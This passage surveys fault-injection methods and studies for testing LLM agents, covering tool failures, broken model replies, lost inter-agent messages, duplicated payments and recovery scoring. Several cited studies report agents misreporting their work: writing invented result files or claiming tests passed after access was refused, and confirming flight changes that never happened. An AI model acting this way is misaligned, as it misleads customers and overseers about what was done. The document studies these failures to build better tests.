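The alternative is to decide in advance where the fault occurs. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) specifies each fault by its location, the input or call number that triggers it, and the change to make. For the airline agent, the tester might make the first flight search time out and leave every other call alone. Every agent then gets the same single fault, whether it makes five calls or ten.

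An agent can still avoid the fault by using different tools. ToolMaze handles this by attaching the fault to a group of equivalent tools and applying it to whichever one the agent calls first. The other tools in the group keep working, so the agent can recover by switching to one of them.

AgentCheck, an open-source tool that works over MCP, injects faults by replaying a recorded run. It first runs the agent normally and stores every tool reply. It then reruns the task with the stored replies, changing only one of them, such as the first reply from the flight search. If the agent makes a call that wasn't recorded, AgentCheck sends it to the real tool, or to a mock if the tester has connected one.

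This method makes it easy to check whether a fix works, because the same fault occurs before and after the fix. Mazumder and Lia added automatic retries to their weakest agent, which used a Llama model. Its success on timeouts rose from 3 of 10 scenarios to all 10, but none of the fixes they tried helped much with outdated data. They tested only ten scenarios for each fault type and wrote many of them themselves, so the exact rates mean little for other agents.

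| Method | What agents have in common | Good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a fault on each call | the fault rate | estimating success at a rate measured in real use | agents that make more calls meet more faults |
| One draw at the start of a run | the mix of faults drawn | comparing overall damage from a fault profile | a permanent fault affects every later call |
| Fault at a chosen step | the fault and its position | comparing agents or checking a fix | the chosen step may be unusually easy or hard |

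A fixed position is better for comparing two agents, provided the tester tries several positions. A timeout may be trivial during the first search but difficult to handle after the customer has agreed to a fare. Whichever method the tester uses, the results should include the number of tool calls, faults that fired, and runs without a fault.

### From ChaosLLM to MCP-Injector

MCP-Injector was developed from Iannillo's ChaosLLM, which can make a tool unreachable, slow, unresponsive or wrong. Its 225 runs covered five tasks, five faults and three models, with three repetitions. Slow tools had no effect in any of the 45 runs that tested them, because the agent waited and the 60-second limit was long enough.

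In ChaosLLM, every fault lasted for the whole run. Iannillo wrote that most real incidents are transient, and he named transient faults and a version for MCP as next steps. MCP-Injector works over MCP and can inject transient faults, but its experiment produced too few of them to study. How agents handle transient faults, which Iannillo called a high priority, is still an open question in this line of work.

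### Other local tools

Several small projects offer ready-made fault injection on the tester's own machine. One of them, Flakestorm, injects faults into models as well as tools, checks the agent's responses against rules in a configuration file, and can replay failures recorded in real use. The open-source version works with models run locally through Ollama, and a hosted version is in early access.

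BalaganAgent is an open-source Python package that wraps an agent's tool calls. According to *Chaos Engineering for AI Agents*, it can inject tool failures, delays, false outputs, damaged context and exhausted budgets. The user sets a single "chaos level", such as 0.5, and gets a reliability score and the average time to recovery. On a local machine, recovery time also depends on how fast the model runs, so it isn't comparable between computers.

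Khaos is a command-line tool that focuses more on security but also includes infrastructure faults. HN Showcase includes its maker's description of it as open source and lists six deliberately vulnerable example agents. However, according to exordex's announcement, *We just released Khaos SDK and khaos-examples (BSL 1.1)*, it uses the Business Source License, which makes the code available but normally restricts production use. That license doesn't meet the usual definition of open source, so a company should read the terms before using it.

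The makers of these three tools cite no independent study showing that the tools' scores predict failures in real use. MCP-Injector and AgentCheck have published evaluations, but their own makers ran them. A tester can do a basic check in an afternoon. With the fault rate at zero, the agent's results should match those without the tool. At 20%, the log should show about one call in five failing. The tester can then remove the agent's retry code and run the test again with transient faults. If the resilience score doesn't fall, it isn't measuring recovery from those faults.

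## Faults in model replies, agent messages and interrupted actions

A proxy in front of the tools can't imitate every failure an agent may face. The model server can return a broken reply, and an agent that works with other agents can miss one of their messages. An action can also stop partway, after the tool has done its work but before the agent receives the result. Testing each of these failures requires injecting a fault in a different place.

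### Faults in the model's replies

An agent usually sends the conversation to the model server over HTTP, even if the server runs on the same machine. AgentChaos, a Python package that Tan, Sun and colleagues describe in the proceedings of the software engineering conference ASE 2026, patches the HTTP library inside the agent's process. The real model still answers, but the package changes the reply before the agent receives it. The agent's code stays the same, and the trace records both versions of the reply.

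The package has six basic faults: a server error, a timeout, an empty reply, a reply cut off at 30% of its length, garbled characters, and the wrong format. Each fault affects either text or tool calls and follows one of four schedules: a single call, every call, the first three calls, or each call with a 30% probability. That makes 6 × 2 × 4 = 48 configurations. Eight compound faults and nine that vary the position bring the total to 65.

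The experiments covered five agent systems with four models. The table gives the results of four of the systems on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Each figure is the average drop in pass@1 (the share of problems solved on the first attempt) across the fault configurations, in percentage points.

| System | How it works | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Seed-1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
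| MapCoder | planner, coder and debugger in a fixed order | 48.6 | 49.3 | 46.5 | 46.8 |
| MAD | debate between a proposer and a critic | 24.2 | 18.3 | 17.7 | 19.1 |
| AutoGen | coder and code runner in a loop | 19.4 | 21.4 | 15.4 | 20.0 |
| EvoMAC | several agents revising their work | 18.5 | 23.5 | 19.9 | 20.6 |

The robustness ranking varies by model in the figures on AgentChaos' website, *Evaluate agent robustness before deployment*, although the site claims it is identical for all four models. MapCoder always lost the most, but EvoMAC lost the least with Claude and the second most with the other three models. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that a fixed sequence of steps is fragile. For example, if the planner's reply is cut off, the coder works from an incomplete plan.

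The fifth system, Mini-SE, lost only 0.87 points on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks. It may recover well, or it may have solved so few of the tasks to begin with that its score could not fall much.

With a pipeline design, faults on every call lowered pass@1 by up to 62.4%, and a single early fault lowered it by up to 83.9%. A single fault can hardly do more harm than the same fault on every call, so the two maximums are probably averages over different sets of faults. The largest reported loss, 86.4%, came from a compound fault in MapCoder.

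Truncation did the most damage of the basic faults and was the hardest to diagnose. Existing methods identified it only 4.3% of the time. A real engine that reaches its output limit normally reports this in a separate field of the reply, which the stack can check. AgentChaos has a compound fault that cuts the reply and sets this field, so it imitates an output limit better than plain truncation does. Plain truncation is closer to a broken connection or a stack that ignores the field.

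The server error needs a similar check. In the package's example trace, the agent receives the text "HTTP 500: Internal Server Error" instead of the model's answer. A real server error arrives as a status code, and many client libraries retry the request before passing an error to the agent. If the injected error reaches the agent only as text, the test skips those retries and makes the agent look more fragile than it is.

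Several of these faults have different causes on a local engine, and a few hardly occur there.

| Fault | Typical cause with a remote API | Typical cause with a local engine |
|---|---|---|
| Server error | overload or outage | a request the engine rejects, or a tool call it can't parse |
| Rate limit or expired key | the provider's account rules | none, unless the tester sets such rules |
| Timeout | network trouble or a busy service | slow hardware or queued requests |
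| Empty reply | a content filter | a model that spends its whole output limit on reasoning |
| Truncated reply | output limit or broken connection | output limit or engine crash |
| Garbled characters | a proxy using the wrong encoding | a template or decoding bug |
| Wrong format | an HTML error page from a proxy | a tool call that the parser leaves as plain text |
| Old reply repeated | a cache at the provider or gateway | unlikely |

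Either kind of model can refuse a request. The *Chaos Testing* documentation for the Strands Agents toolkit covers refusals, empty replies and malformed replies.

### Making a local engine fail

A local engine can also fail in ways that AgentChaos doesn't directly imitate. The easiest to cause is context overflow, where the conversation outgrows the model's context window. If each step of the airline agent adds 1,000 tokens and the tester starts the engine with a window of 8,192 tokens, the ninth request won't fit. The benchmark in *When Agentic Executions Fail* includes context overflow among its ten fault types, and it removes all signs of the injection from the logs before diagnosis. Doing the same is a good way for testers to check whether their own monitoring would notice the fault.

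Memory exhaustion is harder to cause directly. An engine usually reserves its cache memory at startup, so a second program that tries to fill the graphics card later may crash instead of the engine. Linux kills a process outright when main memory runs out, so the tester can imitate the failure more reliably by killing the engine the same way at a chosen request.

A script can then restart the engine with the same settings. The agent first gets a broken connection, then refused connections while the weights load, and then one slow reply because the prefix cache is empty. The stack still has the conversation, but it may run out of retries before the engine is back. This happens if, for example, loading takes 40 seconds and the stack retries after 1, 2 and 4 seconds. These tests should run one task at a time, since killing the engine interrupts every run that is using it.

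Few published results cover how agents cope with these local failures. The closest ready-made tool may be Bernstein, a program that coordinates several agents. Bernstein's *Chaos engineering* describes commands that simulate an agent dying mid-task, a file disappearing and a disk filling up.

### Messages between agents

Some systems divide a task between several agents. For the airline, a planner might ask a worker to find flights. The worker sends the results to a verifier, which checks them and passes them to a fourth agent that makes the decision. Each message can arrive late, incomplete or not at all. *MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) had already included such faults in a broader framework for testing groups of agents. *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied only these faults, in more than 29,000 runs.

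The taxonomy has 29 categories, drawn from 31 standards and earlier studies. Twenty describe causes in the network, from interference on a cable to a dropped connection. Seven describe what the receiving agent sees: a message that is late, missing, incomplete, repeated, out of date, changed in meaning, or not in the agreed format. The last two describe the consequences, either a breakdown in coordination or a bad plan or decision.

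Network faults were poor predictors of the symptoms at the receiving agent. Of 3,600 runs with a low-level fault, 36% showed no recorded symptom there. A fixed delay produced a late message in 58% of cases and a timeout in the rest. A local tester can therefore alter the messages directly instead of introducing network faults, especially since agents on one machine often run inside a single program.

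The main experiment used 100 tasks in shopping, website administration, online forums, software repair and office work. Zhou and colleagues ran each task with three models, three arrangements of agents, seven conditions and three repetitions, for a total of 18,900 runs. One condition had no fault, and in another the request to the worker was lost. In each of the other five, the worker's findings either were lost, missed a deadline, or arrived incomplete, altered or out of date.

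Every faulted run had a matching clean run with the same task, model, arrangement and repetition number. Messages in the clean runs passed through the same interception code, which returned them unchanged. Zhou and colleagues checked that each fault reached its target, and excluded the 318 of 16,200 faulted runs in which the task ended before the fault could do so.

Of the 15,882 runs that received a fault, 80.2% failed. Some of these tasks would have failed anyway, so a better measure is how often the faulted run failed when the matching clean run succeeded. This figure was about 97% for each of the two arrangements that pass information along a single path, either through a chain of agents or through a supervisor. The third arrangement, called Flat, also sends the worker's findings straight to the deciding agent, and its figure was between 37% and 62%, depending on the model.

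Flat's advantage comes partly from the test's design. The extra branch copies the worker's findings before the injector alters them, so a fault in the handoff never affects that copy. When the fault occurred before the worker had produced its findings, Flat's success rate was within 0.7 points of the others. A second path helps if the fault doesn't reach it, but this experiment doesn't measure how often both paths would fail together.

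The timing of the loss mattered too. In the administration tasks, the agents read tables from a website in a loop. Zhou and colleagues examined 110 single-path DeepSeek runs in which one of these tables was lost. A later table arrived in 82 runs, and 74 of those succeeded. All 28 runs without a later table failed. When the final handoff was lost instead, the loop had already ended, and none of the 110 matched runs succeeded.

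An incomplete message may go unnoticed. Zhou and colleagues call a failure silent if work continues with no immediate sign of trouble and the task later fails. Of 8,335 failures with complete detection records, 1,722 (20.7%) were silent.

| Fault in the message | Share of failures that were silent |
|---|---|
| Part of the content missing | 76.2% |
| Meaning altered | 26.3% |
| Old message replayed | 10.0% |
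| Request to the worker missing | 2.3% |
| Final findings missing or past the deadline | 0% |

These figures depend on how runs are scored. In one forum task, the worker's message arrived without three required pieces of evidence, and the verifier accepted it. The final answer was still correct, but the run counted as a failure because the evidence was incomplete. This rule makes sense for work that will be audited, but a tester who scored only the answer would count fewer failures.

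Zhou and colleagues also tested two kinds of protection. One resends missing messages and ignores duplicates. The other checks whether the evidence is complete and consistent, and fetches it again if not. Of 106 failures without protection, the first recovered 72 and the second recovered the other 34, with no overlap. Resending doesn't help with bad evidence because the second copy contains the same error, such as a wrong fare.

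Fetching the evidence again works only if the new copy arrives intact. In a test with 18 runs per condition, adding both protections raised the single-path chain's successes from 0 to 18 when only the first handoff was faulty. When the fault also affected the recovery messages, the chain still had 0 successes with both protections. A tester should therefore repeat the fault on at least one recovery attempt, just as a tool fault should sometimes continue past the first retry.

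For a smaller setup, *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) presents llmmas-otel, a tool that can drop or delay messages between agents and delay a model's reply. Testers can configure it to target, for example, only the planner's messages in one phase of the work. It marks each fault in the trace at the affected message or model call, so testers can easily check that the fault happened where they intended.

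### A payment that happens twice

Suppose the airline customer has agreed to pay 35 euros for the new flight.

1. The agent calls the payment tool with the booking reference and the amount.
2. The payment service charges the card and records the payment.
3. The reply gets lost. After 60 seconds, the stack tells the model that the call timed out.
4. The model assumes that the payment failed and calls the tool again.
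5. The service charges the card a second time, and this reply arrives.
6. The agent tells the customer that it has charged 35 euros. The customer has paid 70.

To inject this fault, the proxy has to call the payment tool first and then replace the successful reply with a timeout.

The second call may be an automatic retry that the model didn't choose. According to Woo and colleagues, a plugin for Google's Agent Development Kit retries a failed tool call up to three times. If each payment went through but its reply was lost, one instruction could lead to four payments.

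Never retrying is also unsafe, because the first payment may really have failed. The table shows how many payments the customer makes under four policies, assuming any retry works.

| When the first payment takes effect | No retry | Retry at once | Check the records, then retry if nothing is there | Retry with an idempotency key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Before the timeout | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
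| After the agent has checked | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

An idempotency key is an identifier that the caller attaches to a request, such as a payment. The service stores the key with the payment and doesn't charge the card again if another request arrives with the same key. This works only if the service supports idempotency keys and the retry uses the original one.

Stacks can calculate the key so that the model doesn't have to remember it. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes it as a hash of the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and a time period. Under the paper's design, every attempt at an action should carry the same key, but a stack that recalculates the key each time could break that rule. If the time period ends between attempts, the retry gets a new key and the customer pays twice. The same happens if the model rewords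 the payment description. But if the period is long, the service may treat two genuine payments of 35 euros as one.

A read-back check looks at the existing records before retrying a request. It works without idempotency keys, but it can miss a first request that hasn't taken effect yet. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) describes a run in which Claude Opus 5.5 tried to publish a LinkedIn announcement and got a timeout. It listed the recent posts, then published the announcement again. The first request took effect 90 seconds into the run, so the announcement appeared twice, and the agent reported the task as completed. In another run, the same model attached its own idempotency key to a Mastodon post, and its retry caused no duplicate. These are individual traces, so they don't show how often a model takes either precaution.

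### Counting the payments

A verifier that checks only the final booking will miss the second payment, because the flight is correct either way. The mock payment service should therefore add a row to a log each time it charges the card, whatever reply the agent receives. The verifier then counts the rows:

```python
def grade_payment(log, booking, amount):
    paid = [row for row in log
            if row.type == "payment" and row.booking == booking]
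    if len(paid) == 0:
        return "missing"
    if len(paid) > 1:
        return "duplicate"
    return "once" if paid[0].amount == amount else "wrong amount"
```

The function counts payments by booking because the task calls for exactly one payment. Counting by idempotency key would miss a duplicate that has a new key or no key. If a task has two genuine payments for the same booking, the tester has to give each a separate expected entry.

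The harness must also wait for any delayed payments before it counts the payments. If it grades the run as soon as the agent stops, a payment that takes effect at 90 seconds won't be in the log. The harness should also record whether the agent told the customer that the outcome was uncertain.

### Checkpoints and recovery

The agent itself can crash in the middle of a payment. After a restart, it resumes from a checkpoint, a saved record of its progress. If the stack saves the checkpoint only after the payment, a crash between the two steps means the checkpoint won't show the payment, and the restarted agent pays again. If the stack instead marks the payment as done before making it, the payment may never be made after a crash.

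The usual solution is to write two log entries, one before the call ("about to pay") and one after it ("paid"). If a restarted agent finds only the first, the payment may or may not have gone through, and the agent can check with the payment service, a step called reconciliation. Another option is compensation, or undoing an action, for example by refunding the second payment. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) adds log-based recovery of this kind to existing agent frameworks without changing the agent's code.

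Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, measured the effect of each of these mechanisms separately. Xu replayed the actions requested in 96 saved model replies from 24 invented cases, so no model ran during the fault tests. The actions added an alert, updated a support ticket, or moved a case from one status to another. Xu injected ten kinds of fault, including crashes before and after the action, lost replies and failed disk writes, in 7,513 trials on each of Windows and Linux. Xu counted duplicates in the target system's own record of every change, which was separate from the agent's log.

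In the first round, Xu could not verify that the lost-reply faults had taken effect, so a second round tested them again with better records. These are the Linux results, with 100 trials per setup. The three simpler setups all gave the same counts.

| Setup | Action repeated | Outcome left uncertain | Eventually succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple setups without keys or recovery | 66 | 100 | 0 |
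| Keys and log, but no reconciliation | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Keys, log and reconciliation | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The simple setups repeated every alert and every ticket update, but none of the status changes. The target accepted a status change only if the case still had the old status, so it rejected the second attempt. A payment service can offer similar protection by refusing to charge for a booking with nothing left to pay. Repeated ticket updates left the ticket with the right final value and may have done no harm, although Xu counts them as duplicates.

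The paper's title refers to the setup without reconciliation. The keys prevented every duplicate, but the agent's runtime never determined whether the action had happened. This is partly because, by its own rules, the runtime reports any unfinished action in its log as uncertain and doesn't resend the request. Many payment services return the original result when a key is repeated, so a single retry to one of them would settle the question. Xu's claim is strongest for services that don't return the original result, and for agents that lose the key in a crash.

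Without the log, the runtime had no record of completing the action in any of the 170 trials where the target had carried one out. The full setup had no such cases. Recovery succeeded in 200 of 300 trials without the log and in all 300 with it. The setup without the log removed several related functions at once, so the result doesn't show which of them mattered.

The full setup processed about 42 actions per second on Linux, compared with 319 for the simplest one. The slowdown hardly matters for an agent that waits seconds for each model reply. A more serious drawback is that the runtime does not mark an action as finished without saved evidence. When Xu made the evidence writes fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved.

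Xu's preprint hasn't been peer-reviewed, and its data and code aren't public. The same person built the runtime and the target system, and results such as 0 and 100 out of 100 mostly reflect how deterministic code behaves on a small set of repeated inputs. Because the study replayed saved replies, its results don't show how often a model would retry, check the records first or tell the customer that the outcome is uncertain. Measuring that requires live runs of the agent, with separate faults before the payment, after it, and after the agent's first check.

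## What a recovery result shows

A live agent has to decide what to do after a fault, and carrying on isn't always right. A single recovery rate combines cases that call for different responses. If the flight search is briefly overloaded, the agent should search again. If the airline has withdrawn the agent's access, the agent should stop and tell the customer. If the search returns a plausible but false fare, the agent first has to notice the error.

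### The right response to each kind of error

The table applies the four kinds of error that Woo and colleagues distinguish to the airline agent.

| Kind | What the tool returns | Right response | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transient | "too many requests" | repeat the same call | giving up |
| Fixable | "date must be YYYY-MM-DD" | correct the date and call again | repeating the same call |
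| Unrecoverable | "no permission to change group bookings" | stop and tell the customer | more calls, or a false confirmation |
| Ambiguous | "file not found" | depends on the context | assuming that one response always fits |

Repeating a call is right only if it is safe, since a payment that timed out may already have gone through.

A score that rewards only completed tasks penalizes an agent for correctly stopping when a task is impossible. Suppose a test has 100 flight-change tasks with one error each, and 40 of the errors are transient, 30 are fixable and 30 are unrecoverable. Agent A responds correctly every time, so it completes 70 tasks and reports the other 30 as impossible. Agent B completes the same 70 but falsely tells the other 30 customers that their flights have been changed. A verifier that checks the bookings gives both agents 70%, and a judge that reads only the final messages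 might give B 100%. Scoring the right response to each error gives A 100% and B 70%.

Agents do make B's mistake. Woo and colleagues gave the coding agent Qwen Code six small projects in which it had to fetch data, write a result file and run some tests. In one condition, the data service always refused access, so any result file the agent wrote was invented. With the error delivered in the usual way, the agent wrote a result file in 2 of 6 runs with Qwen3-8B and 3 of 6 with Qwen3-32B.

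Grading a correct stop also takes care. A keyword search counted 7 of those 12 runs as reporting the access problem. Woo and colleagues read the messages and found that in one of the seven the agent claimed the tests had passed, in another it only listed possible causes, and in two it reported the error but left an invented file behind. A verifier for stopping should therefore check the files and later tool calls as well as the final message.

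ToolMaze (Zhu et al.) calculates a recovery rate over only the runs that met the fault, and counts stopping as recovery when no other route is left. It also measures wasted effort as a recovery cost. If the shortest way to finish after the fault takes four calls and the agent uses eight, its recovery cost is 1 − 4/8 = 0.5. A failed run has a recovery cost of 1.

However, a pass on ToolMaze doesn't necessarily show that an agent handled the fault well. Woo and colleagues used its simplest tasks, which have no alternative route. Under a permanent fault, the benchmark's program passes a run if the agent reaches the broken tool and then calls no other tool, even if it never explains the problem to the user. Under a transient fault, the model itself must call the failed tool at least twice, so an agent stack that retries automatically, without involving the model, fails even if it completes the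 task.

### Noticing a fault and recovering from it

An agent that never notices a fault needs a different fix from one that notices but can't find a way around it. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026), the paper behind the Loud/Quiet tasks, measured these two problems separately. It tested six models in three pairs, each with a reasoning model and an ordinary model from the same family. Each faulted run had one fault: a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed parameter, or a wrong value. The wrong values kept the expected format. For example, a number might change by 20% to 60%, or a list might lose an item.

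A language model then read the tool call, the result and the agent's next message, and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. To measure recovery, Kraishan compared the final state of the environment with the state the agent's model had reached in a separate run without faults.

| Condition | Agent treated the result as a problem | Final state matched a fault-free run |
|---|---|---|
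| No fault | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% |

Agents responded to nearly all the explicit errors but to only 58.8% of the wrong values. That figure overstates how many wrong values they detected, because they also reported problems with 26.8% of normal results. If they would have flagged 26.8% of the wrong values anyway, the share x that they really detected satisfies 0.268 + 0.732x = 0.588, so x is about 44%.

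Two fault-free runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, which is the baseline for the last column. The figures of around 60% are therefore within ordinary variation, and only the missing tool clearly lowered recovery. Some of that drop may come from agents that were right to stop, since an agent that stops and reports that a tool it needs is missing won't reach the fault-free state.

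The 60.4% for wrong values is also less reassuring than it looks, because the fault changed what the agent read but not the stored records. If an airline agent told a customer the wrong fare and changed nothing, the records would still match the fault-free state.

Across all faults, agents recovered about as often when they noticed the problem (55.6% of runs) as when they didn't (55.7%). But this comparison mixes faults that are hard to notice with faults that are hard to overcome. Among runs with the same type of fault, the odds of recovery were about 1.5 times as high when the agent noticed the problem, though this link weakened and was no longer statistically significant once Kraishan also accounted for the model.

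The reasoning models detected faults 9.3 percentage points less often than their non-reasoning counterparts, changed their next action 10.4 points more often, and recovered about equally often. Three pairs of models are too few to generalize from, and one of the reasoning models sometimes wrote its tool calls as plain text, so those calls never ran.

The measure of noticing depends on what agents write, so an agent that suspects a problem but doesn't mention it counts as not noticing. Kraishan's own labels agreed with the judge's on 85.9% of 92 runs. A limit of 15 tool calls ended 27% of all runs, and some of those agents might have recovered with more calls.

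### How often agents accept false results

ToolMaze shows a similar gap between explicit and silent faults. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of tasks without faults, 49% when one call returned an error, and 6% when one call returned a false result. When Zhu and colleagues used a prompt that warned of tool failures and suggested how to respond, completion rose to 75.5% with an error and 28% with a false result.

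With this warning, the models recovered on average from 81% of one-call errors but only 28% of one-call silent faults. For permanent faults, they recovered from 38% of explicit errors and 18% of silent faults. The average gap of 37 percentage points understates the problem with permanent faults, because agents handled even the explicit ones badly, which left less room for a gap.

ToolMaze's silent faults include physically impossible values, irrelevant replies and missing fields, many of which should be easier to spot than a slightly outdated fare. However, under the benchmark's instructions, agents must never replace a tool result with their own knowledge. This rule discourages invented answers, but it may also discourage agents from questioning a result they know is wrong.

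Larger models were only slightly better at recovery. Across six open-weight models, fault-free success rose by about 18 points for each tenfold increase in size, but recovery rose by only 5 points. The models came from several makers and differed in more than size, so this is weak evidence about the effect of scaling one model.

*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026), previously titled *Agents Trust Tools Too Much*, covers more models and directly examines what the user receives. It tested 14 models with false results from web search, a second language model and a program that runs code. On average, agents adopted more than a third of the false results from each tool, and 68.0% of those from web search. The false results often replaced answers that the models got right without tools. Some agents questioned a result in their reasoning, or stated the correct answer, and still gave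 the user the false one, usually without a warning. Kraishan's measure, which is based on whether the agent reacts in its next message, might count such a run as a success.

Agents can also trust a tool too much when nobody has tampered with it. In *When the Tool Decides* (2026), language-model agents could consult a graph neural network, which classifies items partly by their links to other items. The agents generally adopted its answers wholesale, and the stronger language models did so more, even where they had better alternatives.

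The evidence on whether a prompt can fix this is mixed. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, asking agents to verify results reduced adoption for all three tools and mostly preserved accuracy when the results were correct. ToolMaze's warning also helped. But when Kraishan asked two Claude models to check briefly after each call whether the result was what they expected, detection of wrong values went from 60.6% to 59.6%. ToolMaze's warning was more specific and included instructions on when to stop, which may explain part of the difference. A tester who adds such a prompt should also test it without faults to see whether it increases false alarms.

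### An airline update that never happened

A high adoption rate doesn't show that agents ignore evidence, because they may never have seen any. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline customer who asks to change a reservation. The agent calls the update function. The injector blocks the update, leaving the reservation unchanged, but returns "success".

In one run, the agent tells the customer that the flight has changed and then reads the reservation, which still shows the old flight. In another, the agent reads the unchanged reservation first but tells the customer anyway that the flight has changed. Both claims are false, but only the second agent already had contrary evidence in the conversation when it made the claim.

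He et al. say that an agent adopts a fault if it treats the falsehood as true in at least one message, tool call or handoff to another agent. A lookup made to check a suspicious value doesn't count. They define first use more broadly, as the first message, call or handoff after the fault that depends on the affected fact, whether or not the agent gets the fact right.

Valid counterevidence has to meet five conditions:

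- **Authority.** The source is at least as authoritative as the false result.
- **Entity.** It concerns the same thing, here the same reservation.
- **Scope.** It concerns the same state or request. A reservation read before the update says nothing about whether the update worked.
- **Independence.** The injector has not altered it to agree with the falsehood.
- **Sufficiency.** Together with what the agent already knows about the task and tools, it is enough to contradict the falsehood.

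The evidence must also appear in the conversation. The tester may know from the database that the update failed, but that doesn't help the agent.

The benchmark uses the retail and airline environments of τ-bench and has four types of fault.

| Fault | What the agent receives | What contradicts it |
|---|---|---|
| Return date | a return date that is too early | the outbound flight, in the same reply |
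| Payment source | the wrong type of payment | the payment's identifier, in the same reply |
| Item option | the wrong option for an ordered item | the product record, once the agent has matched it to the item |
| Suppressed update | "success", with the reservation unchanged | a later look at the reservation |

He and colleagues prepared 30 cases of each type. For every case, they confirmed that an agent could find the evidence through ordinary tool calls before it first needed the fact. They tested five model configurations and injected faults only into tasks that the same configuration had already solved without one. Three configurations ran each case three times and two ran it once, for 1,191 faulted runs in total. The main analysis uses only the first repetition.

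In that analysis, 141 runs had a suppressed update. The models differed greatly in whether they checked the reservation, and when.

| Model | Runs | Evidence before first use | Evidence after first use | No evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-flash | 30 | 25 | 1 | 4 |
| deepseek-v4-pro | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| gpt-5.6-luna | 29 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 25 | 2 | 20 | 3 |
| claude-sonnet-5 | 27 | 1 | 6 | 20 |
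| Total | 141 | 57 | 27 | 57 |

Agents adopted the false "success" in 101 of the 141 runs. The claim each of these runs supports depends on whether and when counterevidence appeared. It appeared before the first use of the false "success" in 17 runs, after the first use in 27, and never in the other 57.

| Adopted runs | What they support |
|---|---|
| All 101 | the false result led to a false statement or action |
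| The 17 with evidence before first use | the agent relied on the falsehood despite evidence it had already received |
| The 27 with evidence after first use | the agent relied on the falsehood too early, and may or may not have corrected itself later |
| The 57 with no evidence | the agent relied on the falsehood without a check that was available to it |

Both deepseek-v4-pro and gpt-5.6-terra adopted the fault in every run. This does not prove that they ignore evidence, because deepseek-v4-pro never received any in time and gpt-5.6-terra received it in time only twice.

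In the published counts, 17 of the 57 runs (30%) in which the agent had the evidence in time ended in adoption, compared with all 84 of the other runs. However, at least 13 of the 17 came from deepseek-flash, so they are weak evidence about agents in general. The comparison also does not prove that checking caused the lower rate, since the models that check may be more careful in other ways too.

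A paired test gives better evidence about checking. He et al. removed an interface cue that prompted agents to read the reservation back. Across 115 pairs of runs, the agent read it back in 18 runs without the cue, down from 61 with it, and saw the evidence before first use in none, down from 54. Adoption rose from 76 runs to all 115. A small change in a tool's wording can therefore greatly change how reliable an agent appears.

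The return-date fault more strongly suggests that agents overlook evidence. Agents adopted the false date in all 149 runs, even though the same reply included an outbound flight that contradicted it. They adopted the wrong payment type in 89 of 150 runs. For item options, they adopted the fault in 15 of 25 runs when the evidence appeared before first use, and in 32 of 33 when it appeared after.

The agent's final message can also be misleading about recovery. Of the 27 agents that saw the unchanged reservation too late, 26 no longer endorsed the false claim at the end. Of the 17 that saw it in time and made the claim anyway, 14 still endorsed it. He and colleagues therefore distinguish between preventing an error, revising a false statement, and repairing its effects. If a customer has already canceled a hotel because of the supposed new flight, an apology revises the statement but doesn't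 repair the damage.

The rates come from four faults in two simulated environments, and other tools could give very different ones. Timing can also change between repetitions. In 11 of 89 groups of repeated runs, the same model on the same case moved from one evidence category to another.

### Finding these events automatically

Reading hundreds of trajectories is slow, so He and colleagues tested whether software could find the same events. Three people independently labeled 120 faulted runs, and a fourth settled disagreements. Before those were settled, the first three agreed closely on adoption (a kappa of 0.97).

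A language-model judge that received the trajectory, the tool descriptions and the airline or retail policy had an F1 score of 0.64 for detecting adoption. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one number, and a perfect score is 1. Telling the judge exactly what the fault was and what would contradict it raised the score to 0.82. Even then, the judge found the exact step where the agent first relied on the falsehood in only 49% of the adopted runs. An adapted version of AgentRx, a tool for diagnosing agent failures, also scored 0.82 and found the step in 51% of them.

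The automated methods often reported that an agent had adopted a fault when it had only met one. The better-informed judge made this error in 16 of the 20 such runs it assessed. AgentRx found over 90% of adoptions when counterevidence appeared before or after first use, but only 9% when none appeared. For suppressed updates, it would therefore miss most agents that never checked the reservation.

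A local tester can avoid part of this problem because the harness has a record of which update it blocked. A short program can find the next time the agent read that reservation and check that no other change happened in between. People then only have to find the first message or action that relied on the update.

### The same error in a different place

How an agent responds to an explicit error also depends on how its stack presents the error. Woo and colleagues tested this by giving models the same error text in different parts of the conversation.

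Their first study used 60 invented scenarios with tools that only look things up, such as flight status or restaurant menus. Each scenario had three versions, in which the error was transient, fixable or unrecoverable. The usual form left the error in the tool's reply. The alternative removed the failed call and its reply, and described the failure in a note at the end of the user's message. They tried both forms with and without a sentence of guidance, such as advice to retry the same call. The table shows how often six models took the right next action.

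| Model | Retried after a transient error: usual form | Retried: note | Stopped after an unrecoverable error: usual form | Stopped: note | Stopped: note with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37% | 100% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 100% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98% | 100% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 12% | 95% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 100% |
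| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 33% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

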